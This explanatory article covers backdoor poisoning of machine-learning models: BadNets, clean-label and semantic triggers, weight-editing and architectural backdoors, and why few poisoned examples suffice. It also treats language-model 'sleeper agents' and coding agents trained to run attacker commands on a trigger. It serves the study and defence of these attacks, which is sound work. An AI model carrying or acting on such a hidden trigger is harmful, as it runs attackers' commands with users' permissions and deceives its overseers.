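# Backdoor poisoning of machine-learning models: how triggers are learned and what the weights reveal

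## What is a backdoor, and how does poisoned training data plant one?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns during training. When a certain pattern appears in the input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose; on all other inputs, it works as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since demonstrated them in large language models, including ones that run commands on a user's computer.

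In the best-known early case, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a standard traffic-sign detection network to sort US signs in photographs taken from a car into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To their dataset of 8,612 images, they added altered copies of some of the stop-sign photographs. Each copy had a picture about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and the label "speed limit" instead of "stop". They tried three pictures (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower) and trained a separate network for each, without changing the network's design.

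On stop signs that carried the trigger, the three networks answered "speed limit" 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time. On ordinary photographs they averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% correct, against 90.0% for a network trained on untouched data. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the class that received the mislabelled images, fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. But a buyer without a clean version of the network for comparison would have had little reason to suspect anything.

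Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is a small sample, but it shows that a pattern pasted in by software can work as a physical object.

### The rule and its vocabulary

The yellow square is the *trigger*, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the *target label*. Language models produce text rather than a class, so for them the term is *target behaviour*. Each doctored photograph is a *poisoned example*, and the *poison rate* is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. The same rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned examples, since 0.1% is a thousand documents in a collection of a million and a million documents in a collection of a billion.

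Written as a rule, the backdoored model f has two branches:

- f(x) = t, if the input x contains the trigger
- f(x) = f₀(x), if it does not

Here t is the target label and f₀(x) is the answer that a model trained without poisoned data would give. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, which measures the upper branch. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which measures the lower branch. Ordinary test inputs don't contain the trigger, so they test only the lower branch, and a high score on them gives no information about the upper one.

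A backdoor's target label can vary with the input. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify each handwritten digit as the next one up whenever a small bright mark appeared in the corner of the image. The network did so for more than 99% of marked images. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained only on clean data.

An attacker who could choose the architecture would build this rule from one network that classifies the sign, another that looks for the trigger, and a switch between them. Gu and colleagues assumed that the buyer specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't add these parts. The same weights must therefore both classify the sign and detect the trigger, and the program contains no "if" statement checking for the trigger that a reviewer could find.

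The same description fits language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned "conditional instruction" and says that models with one are popularly called "sleeper agents". In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained models from scratch on text that included poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works at a computer's command line. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when shown the trigger and behaved normally without it.

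### Varieties of poisoning and of trigger

Anyone who looks through the training set can spot the stop-sign attack, because they will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct and alters only the inputs, so a human check of the labels does not catch it. For instance, the attacker can put the pattern on images that already belong to the target class, and the model learns to treat the pattern as evidence for that class. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) credit a paper titled *Poison Frogs!* with showing that an attacker can poison an image dataset without any single example looking suspicious.

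Triggers can also be fixed or semantic. The yellow square is a fixed trigger, which has the same or nearly the same shape each time, and a defender could in principle search for it. A semantic trigger is a property of the picture's content. Reese and colleagues give the examples of a red car and a person wearing glasses. To plant a semantic trigger, the attacker mislabels some of the photographs that already have the property, without editing any images.

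Semantic triggers suit language models well because so much of what these models process is context. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a harmless demonstration in which models were trained to repair security flaws in program code. On most projects they did only that, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a line that prints the word "Hacked". The models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, and their training included other operating-system kernels so that only Linux would set the behaviour off. There is no secret password for a defender to find, which matters for any detection method that assumes the trigger is short, small or always the same.

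### Neighbouring problems

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly to make a model err. The maker of an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged and computes an alteration that exploits a weakness it already has. Researchers have attacked stop signs this way, using stickers designed around the weaknesses of an unmodified network. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker first, and training teaches the model to respond to it. The distinction is less clear when training on unpoisoned data teaches a model a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Such a pattern, called a *natural backdoor*, can act like a trigger although nobody planted it, and a detector may have trouble telling it from a planted one.

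Plain data corruption also differs from a backdoor because it causes visible errors on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which an attacker who controlled 10% of the training data could make a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. A routine check on held-out examples would expose those errors.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data. One who can write to the file of weights can skip training. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave capable agent models a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network, out of many thousands. This kind of attack leaves no poisoned examples to find. An attacker can also hide the rule in the architecture, as an extra branch in the model's wiring. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing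 Institute, describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues erased all the weights of two backdoored networks and retrained both on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the BadNets backdoor, which came from poisoned data, fell below 2%. A backdoor planted by poisoned data therefore exists only in the learned weights, so that is where to look for it.

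### Weights, training and two measurements

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes the result through a fixed function φ that bends straight lines:

a_next = φ(W a + b)

In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds one probability per class. W is a matrix, and a modern model has hundreds of such matrices. Training sets the entries of W and b. These numbers are all loosely called "weights" or "parameters."

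Training needs a measure of error, the *loss*, which is large when the model's answer is far from the label. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a different handful of examples. It treats poisoned examples the same way as clean ones, so the attacker doesn't have to change the algorithm. If a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit", the correction from that example makes "speed limit" slightly more probable for such pictures.

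Many attempts to find the result in the weights rely on *singular values*, which state how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. Take a matrix that leaves everything as it is:

I = [1 0; 0 1]

(the semicolon separates the rows). It multiplies every input by 1, whatever the direction, so its singular values are 1 and 1. Now suppose that training adds a change

D = [1 1; 1 1]

The sum is [2 1; 1 2]. It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, while (1, −1) still comes out as (1, −1). The singular values of the sum are 3 and 1. D by itself has singular values 2 and 0. It is called *rank one* because it acts along a single direction and sends the other to zero. A matrix with only a few non-zero singular values is *low-rank*.

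If a backdoor is a strong response to one particular pattern, it might appear in the weights as one direction along which a layer acts more strongly than it should. But it is hard to tell how strong is too strong, because training on clean data also produces matrices with large and unequal singular values. The model has to respond strongly to many legitimate patterns.

Detectors therefore need a fair measure, and the usual one is *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives two poisoned models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models 0.6 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

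AUC doesn't account for how rare backdoors are. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, running it on a thousand models, one of them poisoned, would produce about a hundred false alarms and at most one correct detection.

### Who could plant a backdoor, and who could find it

The 2017 experiments covered two possible attackers, a company that trains a model on a customer's behalf and a stranger who uploads a ready-made model for others to adapt. Both remain plausible, but there are now other routes. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so anyone who can publish there has some chance of reaching the training set, which is the route Zhang tested. Datasets for later stages of training often come from public collections, as do finished models. Zeng and colleagues point out that the copy people download is frequently a compressed,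 further-trained or merged version made by a third party, rather than the original release. Inside a company, an employee who can write to the weights could plant a backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems to the internal risks.

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues on Microsoft's security staff warned in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's program runs on the victim's machine. They studied coding agents. A backdoor is more dangerous in an agent than in a sign classifier, where it causes a wrong label, because an agent can issue commands with whatever permissions its user has granted.

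There is much less evidence of real attacks than evidence that attacks are possible. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the weight-editing technique of Zeng and colleagues in a real attack, according to Pogorelec. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner flagged suspicious structures in models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library, but that no public analysis has shown that any of the suspected hidden branches can be activated.

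What a defender can do about any of this depends on what the defender holds.

| The defender holds | Typical position | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | A developer training its own model | Searching the examples for odd groups and removing them |
| The weights | Anyone who downloads a model | Weight analysis, which looks for anomalies in the numbers; trigger inversion, which searches for an input that forces the target |
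| The weights and a *reference model*, known to be clean | A downloader who can also get the trusted original | Comparing the two, matrix by matrix |
| Outputs only | A customer using a model on someone else's server | Trying test inputs; watching for strange inputs and actions |

Someone who downloads a model is normally in the second row. They can't see the training data, and if the attacker edited the model directly, the data would contain no poison anyway. Testing is weak because, under the two-branch rule, the tester would have to find the trigger by luck. Filtering the inputs helps against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads, because the filter can look for those instructions. It helps less against a backdoor, whose trigger can be an innocuous date or project name. But the downloader has all the weights, and if nobody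 has tampered with the architecture, any backdoor must be somewhere in them. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrates on finished models for much the same reason, because organisations that acquire a model from outside can often see little or nothing of how it was trained.

Signatures, hashes and records of origin are a partial substitute at best. They can establish that a file is the one its publisher released but, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes, not that the model behaves safely. They are most useful for moving a downloader from the second row of the table to the third. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers behind the weight-editing work, as saying that reliably detecting such edits requires comparison with the original weights. That comparison can reveal tampering after the original's release, but if the poison was in the web text the original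 learned from, both copies contain the backdoor and the comparison will show no difference.

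## Why does a model learn the trigger, and from how few examples?

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and learning a trigger that always appears with the same label is an easy way to lower it. A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens and why the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs sometimes grows with the training set and sometimes doesn't.

### A model with two weights

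Suppose each example has only two features. The class feature s is +1 or −1 and stands for all the ordinary evidence about the example's class. The trigger feature t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The model weighs the two and adds them:

f = a·s + b·t

The model predicts class +1 when f is positive and class −1 when f is negative. The training set contains 980 clean examples, where t = 0 and the label equals s, and n poisoned examples, where s = +1, t = 1 and the label is −1. Training minimises the sum of squared differences between f and the label (least squares).

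The values a = 1 and b = −2 fit every example exactly. A clean example gives f = s, so clean accuracy is perfect. A poisoned example gives 1 − 2 = −1, because the trigger's weight is twice the size of the class weight and has the opposite sign. One poisoned example gives the same values as five hundred. No clean example contains the trigger, so the clean data don't constrain b, and a single poisoned example is enough to determine it.

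Real training is usually harder on the attacker because it discourages large weights. A common method is to add a penalty, L(a² + b²), to the summed loss. A non-zero b now has a cost, and it grows only as far as the poisoned examples can pay for it:

b ≈ −2n / (n + L)

Meanwhile a stays close to 1. The attack works if a + b is negative, which happens roughly when n exceeds L. With L = 10 and 20 poisoned examples, b is about −1.33 and f on a triggered example is about −0.33, so the attack succeeds. With five poisoned examples, b is about −0.67 and f is about +0.33, so the attack fails. The exact cutoff for L = 10 is n = 9.8, so the attack needs at least ten poisoned examples.

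If the clean data grows a hundredfold, to 98,000 examples, and L stays at 10, the cutoff hardly moves. Ten poisoned examples still suffice, so the poison rate the attacker needs falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. But a developer may add a fixed penalty to the *average* loss, which is the same as letting L grow in proportion to the data. Then L is 1,000, the cutoff is 980 poisoned examples, and the attacker needs about 1%, as before.

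Large language models are often trained on most documents only once, so training can end well before the weights settle, and it helps to follow b step by step. The gradient of one example's squared error with respect to b is 2(f − label)·t. For a clean example t is 0, so b doesn't change. Each poisoned example moves b a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to −2. With a step size of 0.01 that fraction is 2%, and b passes −1 at the 35th poisoned example, whether there are a thousand clean examples in between or a billion. So the number of poisoned examples matters here too, rather than their share of the data, unless training also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Then b decays during the clean stretches, and the attacker needs poisoned examples often enough to offset the decay.

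A real network has no weight that clean data leave entirely alone, so the independence is never this exact.

### Spare capacity

The attack on the two-weight model depends on b being idle. If b were removed, the model could not answer triggered examples differently without misclassifying clean ones. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this observation into a theorem for classifiers with two classes. They define *memorization capacity* as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of models can label arbitrarily while still classifying real data correctly. If the capacity for the available triggers is zero, no backdoor attack can succeed. If it is at least one, some trigger will work, and a capacity of k allows k backdoors at once.

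For a linear classifier, the capacity depends on how much of the input space the data occupy. If inputs have 1,000 dimensions and real data vary along only 300 of them, the capacity is at least 700. Manoj and Blum also prove that with enough unused dimensions, a randomly chosen direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie. They also describe a linear classifier with zero capacity. Its boundary must pass through the origin and its data fill a solid region on both sides, so any tilt of the boundary misclassifies some real examples.

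Their bound on the number of poisoned examples contains no term for the size of the clean set. It is proportional to

(1/ε) × (VC + log(1/δ))

where ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape, δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether, and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the family of models can label in every possible way. This is an early theoretical argument for counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their share. As an estimate it is loose. For a linear classifier, VC is one more than the number of input dimensions, so with 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1 the expression is already around 10,000, and a network with billions of weights would push it far beyond anything that experiments require.

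The theorem also assumes that the learner accepts any model with zero training error. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that also limits the size of the weights and requires a safety margin around the boundary. They show that when the trigger is smaller than that margin and there are many poisoned examples, no permitted model fits all the data, so the developer can detect a problem from the remaining training error. The penalty in the two-weight model has a similar effect, since with five poisoned examples the training error on those five stays large.

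### Why the trigger is learned early

Capacity determines whether a backdoor can exist, but how the corrections from different examples combine determines whether gradient descent finds it, and how soon. In the two-weight model, every poisoned example pushes b in the same direction. Examples of a natural class vary far more. One picture of a ship shows a white hull against blue water, another shows a grey silhouette in fog, and the weight changes that help with the first may do nothing for the second or even hurt.

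If each correction is an arrow of length 1, a hundred arrows pointing the same way add up to length 100, while a hundred in random directions add up to about 10. Matching a hundred aligned arrows would therefore take about 10,000 random ones. Corrections from a fixed patch are close to perfectly aligned. Those from ordinary pictures of ships fall somewhere between the two cases, because the pictures share features that let a network learn the class.

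Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, suggest that backdoors form quickly because a trigger needs only a simple detector. If so, a small network should learn the trigger before a deep one does. To test this, they added a two-layer branch to an image classifier, running directly from the input to the final layer, and trained it together with the original network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At the start, the error signals reaching the two parts were about equal in size. Over the first six epochs (passes through the training set), the ratio of the small branch's signal to the original network's stayed near 1.0 for clean images. For poisoned images, it rose to more than 20 with a BadNets patch and more than 1,000 with two clean-label attacks.

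These ratios compare two branches of one network, so they measure the cancellation of natural gradients only indirectly. Part of the gap arises because Zhu and colleagues gave the small branch an attention mechanism, which amplifies any region that predicts the label. Without further intervention, the deep branch eventually learns the trigger too. But when the researchers added loss terms to keep the two branches apart, discarding the small branch removed most of the backdoor. On a 100-class dataset, average attack success over five attacks fell from 96.18% to 0.01%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.22% to 74.36%.

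Evidence that backdoors form early goes back to at least *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which compared the loss on clean and poisoned training images for nine attacks. In every case, the loss on poisoned images dropped much faster during the first few epochs, and it dropped fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates. A larger comparison, *BackdoorBench* (2024), found the same pattern in most cases, with faster learning at higher poison rates. In some BadNets runs, however, the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones, so a defence that discards whatever the model learns first would miss the poisoned examples in those runs.

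*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information a network's last hidden layer retained about each input during training, and plots how that layer grouped the examples. With a BadNets patch on 10% of the training images, the poisoned examples formed a separate cluster early in training. The cluster later split into smaller groups that reflected what the pictures originally showed, such as ships or dogs, so the network had learned the trigger before it learned the original content of the poisoned images.

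Other triggers behaved differently. Images poisoned by WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture, did not separate from clean ones until later in training. Images with a faint pattern blended over the whole picture separated at once, and the network then discarded nearly all other information about them. When Liu and colleagues cut the poison rate to 1%, the network's predictions on patched images became less certain. Early learning is therefore typical when the trigger is conspicuous and constant and the poison rate is high, but less reliable otherwise.

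A model can learn a trigger without gradient descent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several simple classifiers trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Attack success ranged from 96.7% to 100%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. One classifier, a random forest, builds decision trees without using gradients, and it reached 100% on the digits at all three poison rates. Almost any learning method can use a pattern that perfectly predicts a label, and a neural network learns to do so by summing gradients.

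### Trading trigger strength against poison

So far the trigger has been either present or absent. It can also be faint or strong, and an attacker can make up for scarce poison with a stronger trigger. Let t equal α instead of 1 whenever the trigger is present, both in training and afterwards. In the two-weight model with a penalty, the attack then works roughly when

n·α² > L

Doubling the strength has the same effect as quadrupling the number of poisoned examples. If L grows with the data, the condition depends on the poison rate instead of the number of poisoned examples, and the required strength scales as rate^(−1/2).

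Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, asked whether this exchange rate holds for networks that learn their own features. Many theoretical results cover "lazy" training, in which the network's internal features barely change and only the final readout adapts, but practical networks reshape their features to suit the data. To compare the two, they solved a small model exactly.

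The inputs form two clouds of Gaussian noise, centred on +μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the positive class, shifts those points a distance α in the direction v, and relabels them as negative. (The classes are equally large, so π is twice the poison rate of the whole set, which leaves the scaling unchanged.) The model is a single quadratic neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The term w·x is an ordinary linear classifier. The next term is the squared distance of x along a direction u, multiplied by a trained coefficient β. Setting β to zero gives a model without feature learning. For the model with feature learning, Seddik and Seddik point u at the trigger, after correcting for the noise, and fit β by least squares.

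In both cases the clean accuracy is

Φ(S) + O(π²)

Here S is the distance from the midpoint to each class centre, measured in units of the noise, and Φ(S) is the best accuracy any classifier could reach. The poison shifts the boundary by an amount proportional to π. One class loses about as much accuracy as the other gains, so the first-order effects cancel and only a term in π² remains. At π = 0.01, π² is 0.0001, so there is very little change for a test of clean accuracy to detect.

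Attack success depends on how strongly the model responds to a triggered input. Let A be the trigger's displacement in units of noise.

- Without feature learning, training gives the trigger direction a weight proportional to πA. A triggered input lies a distance A along that direction, so the trigger contributes about πA² to the output.
- With feature learning, training sets β in proportion to πA². The squared feature of a triggered input is about A², so the contribution is about πA⁴.

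The trigger strength A must grow as π^(−1/2) to keep πA² constant as π shrinks, but only as π^(−1/4) to keep πA⁴ constant. An attacker with a hundredth as much poison therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger in the linear model and about 3.2 times stronger in the model that learns features. The table gives the trigger strengths, in units of noise, that the limiting formulas require for 90% attack success when S = 1.5.

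| Poisoned share of the source class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Feature learning makes the attack easier but barely changes its maximum success rate. With or without feature learning, the success rate levels off as the trigger grows, at about 98.5% for S = 1.5, because noise along the class direction makes the attack fail on a few triggered inputs.

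The exact solution relies on strong idealisations. It assumes Gaussian noise, an effectively infinite training set, and a learned feature that Seddik and Seddik set to point at the trigger. They checked the last assumption by training every part of the neuron, including u. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16, and attack success stayed within 0.03 of the best value that any direction could give. Partial overlap is therefore enough, and less is needed as poison becomes rarer. At π = 0.0001, the quadratic term starts to dominate once the overlap passes roughly a tenth of its maximum.

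For tests closer to real data, they used pairs of classes from three image sets: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. They measured each pair's averages and covariances, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values, and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with feature learning and −1/2 without. For the digits at π = 0.01 and α = 1, attack success was 97% with feature learning and 15% without. But the points were synthetic, and the poisoning rate π ranged only from 1% to 36%, far above the rates that matter for web-scale text. A neural network also needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features than when it could not, which suggests that at least the direction of the effect extends beyond the single neuron.

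Strengthening the trigger in training, but not in the attack, can make the attack fail. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in both, but in practice the two can differ. The size of a sticker on a road sign is limited, while the pattern in the training images can be as bold as the attacker likes. In the two-weight model with L = 10 and n = 20, suppose the trigger's strength after training is 1. If the training strength is also 1, b is about −1.33 and the attack works. If the training strength is 2, a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so b is only about −0.89 and the attack fails.

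In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved that in a broad class of linear models, when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples, the model's response to the trigger direction rises with the strength of the trigger used in training, peaks and then declines. Very strong triggers make the poisoned examples so easy to classify that those examples stop producing much gradient. Clean accuracy rises over the same range because the poisoned examples no longer distort the boundary between the real classes. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in results averaged over 25 runs of ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

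They also found that a trigger works best along directions in which clean data vary little, where the classifier has little evidence to counter it. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their text states the opposite.

A model can learn a trigger from a single poisoned example if the trigger is strong enough. In the two-weight model with L = 10, it must be stronger than about 3.2. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Earlier proofs for one example assumed that the attacker knew all of the training data or its exact distribution. In this proof, the attacker needs to know only a bound R on the length of any input, the number N of training examples, the training method and its penalty, and the range of the model's outputs. For multi-layer networks, the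 attacker must also know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example.

The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most data. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example must then have a length of at least

r > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C))

where τ bounds the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and any clean example, and C is the weight that training gives to the data relative to the penalty. If the direction is exactly perpendicular, τ is 0 and the size of the training set drops out. Otherwise the required length grows in proportion to N. With N = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned example would have to be about a thousand times as long as the longest clean input. In tests on standard datasets, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% attack success with far smaller examples than this worst case. They also proved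 that the poison's effect on clean performance shrinks as 1/N. They did not study whether a defender would notice the example, and one of extreme length would be easy to filter out. The theorem rules out a universal minimum above one. It gives little guide to how many ordinary-looking examples an attacker needs.

### Counts measured in language models

For years, researchers expressed the size of poisoning attacks on language models as a percentage of the training data, which made larger models look harder to attack because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

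They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

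Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. They took an increase of 50 after the trigger as a sign of visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes.

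Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the text separate the two effects because they change the amount of clean data but not the model. These runs also showed little dependence on the amount of clean data.

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that needed less compute. They started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and at every rate attack success followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Unexpectedly, the model needed slightly more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch (the group of examples processed in one training step). Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive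 update steps containing poison, so examples packed into one step are partly wasted.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused when the trigger was missing, and they usually refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced it.

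Later work also supports focusing on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it reports very different counts. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden call to a software tool. A run counted as successful if the agent made the hidden call on at least 90% of inputs containing the trigger. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data increased. The clean examples served to limit the hidden call to inputs with the trigger.

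*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor an adapter, a small weight update that people train and share separately from the base model. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, attack success rose above the noise at 15 poisoned examples, reached about 50% at 19 and passed 90% at 23. With 7 billion parameters, 15 examples or fewer were enough to pass 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so it could not be used to locate the threshold.

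Larger image models also learn the trigger from a smaller share of poisoned data. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic design as language models) on data that was 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded 0.19% and 0.15% of the time on the two smaller models and 97.02% of the time on the largest. With 10% of the data poisoned, it succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three.

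Differences in the target behaviour probably explain part of the spread in the counts. Producing gibberish is simple, and a model can do it at any stage of training. Running an attacker's command requires abilities that a model may not have after pretraining alone. In a single-seed run, Zhang pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on text containing 0.1% poison, with a rare string as the trigger. Given 32 attempts at each test, the attack succeeded on 0.2% of tests after pretraining and on 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning. Judged only by the tests after pretraining, the poison would have seemed to fail. Souly and colleagues say that their experiments leave open questions about more complex behaviours and about whether backdoors survive realistic later training. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour at one stage and is not a general minimum.

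### Where theory and experiment do not yet meet

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues measured, but it explains that count only partly. The poison rate fell about 22-fold from the smallest to the largest of the 72 models. To compensate, the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times stronger under the fourth-root law, or about 4.7 times under the square-root law. Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same, and the attack worked equally well. A string of characters also has no obvious strength to adjust. Seddik and Seddik's derivation assumes unlimited data, so it includes a poison rate but no document count and cannot produce a threshold of 250 documents.

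Manoj and Blum's bound is on the number of poisoned examples, and it correctly does not depend on the size of the clean set. But it grows with the model's flexibility, whereas the measured numbers stay flat or fall as models get larger. The two-weight model gives a constant number if the penalty is fixed or if training makes a single pass. However, it does not reproduce the effect of crowded batches, because with small steps, ten poisoned examples in one batch move b about as far as ten in separate batches.

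These accounts also leave out chance. Least squares with a penalty has only one solution for a given dataset, but in the *SilentCall* experiments, runs near the threshold succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and the training loss did not predict which. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses language-model pretraining directly and derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes. None of these theories yet predicts, from a description of the model and the target behaviour, whether an attacker will need twenty poisoned examples or a thousand.

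## Where in the network is the association stored?

The two-weight model stores its whole backdoor in one number, b. A real network has no single weight that holds the backdoor, so researchers trace a triggered input through the layers. At each stage they look for the parts that respond to the trigger and the parts that the attack depends on, which are often different.

### From trigger to target label in an image classifier

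The last layer of an image classifier computes one score per class. If h is the list of numbers that reaches this layer (the *representation* of the image), the score for class c is

score_c = w_c · h + b_c

and the highest score determines the answer. Suppose a trigger adds a displacement Δ to the representation. The target's score relative to the true class then changes by

(w_target − w_true) · Δ

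If a stop sign normally scores 8 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", a trigger that shifts the gap by more than 5 in favor of "speed limit" flips the answer. The earlier layers have to detect the trigger and shift the last layer's input, and the last layer must have weights that turn that shift into the target label. Some detectors therefore examine only the last layer.

Gu and colleagues found the detecting stage by inspecting their networks. In the digit classifiers, a few filters in the first layer (small grids of weights that slide across the image) appeared to be dedicated to the mark in the corner. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer (a layer that applies filters) became active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues suggest that the networks differ because the mark on the digits never moves, while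 a sticker on a road sign appears at many sizes and angles. The traffic-sign network would therefore build up its detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes.

To test whether the attack used these neurons, they multiplied the neurons' incoming weights by 20 and retrained the final layers on Swedish road signs. The amplification reduced accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%. It also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons affected more than the backdoor.

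The displacement shows up when many representations are compared. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after adding a small mark to images of one class, such as planes, and labelling them as another, such as birds. They then collected the representations of all training images labelled "bird" from a layer near the end of the network. If a share ε of these images is poisoned and lies, on average, at a distance d from the real birds, the overall mean moves by only εd. The variance along the line between the two groups grows by

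ε(1 − ε)d²

With ε = 0.1 and d equal to five times the ordinary spread, the mean moves by half the ordinary spread, but the variance rises from 1 to 3.25. The extra variance lies along a single direction, so it raises the largest singular value of the table of representations.

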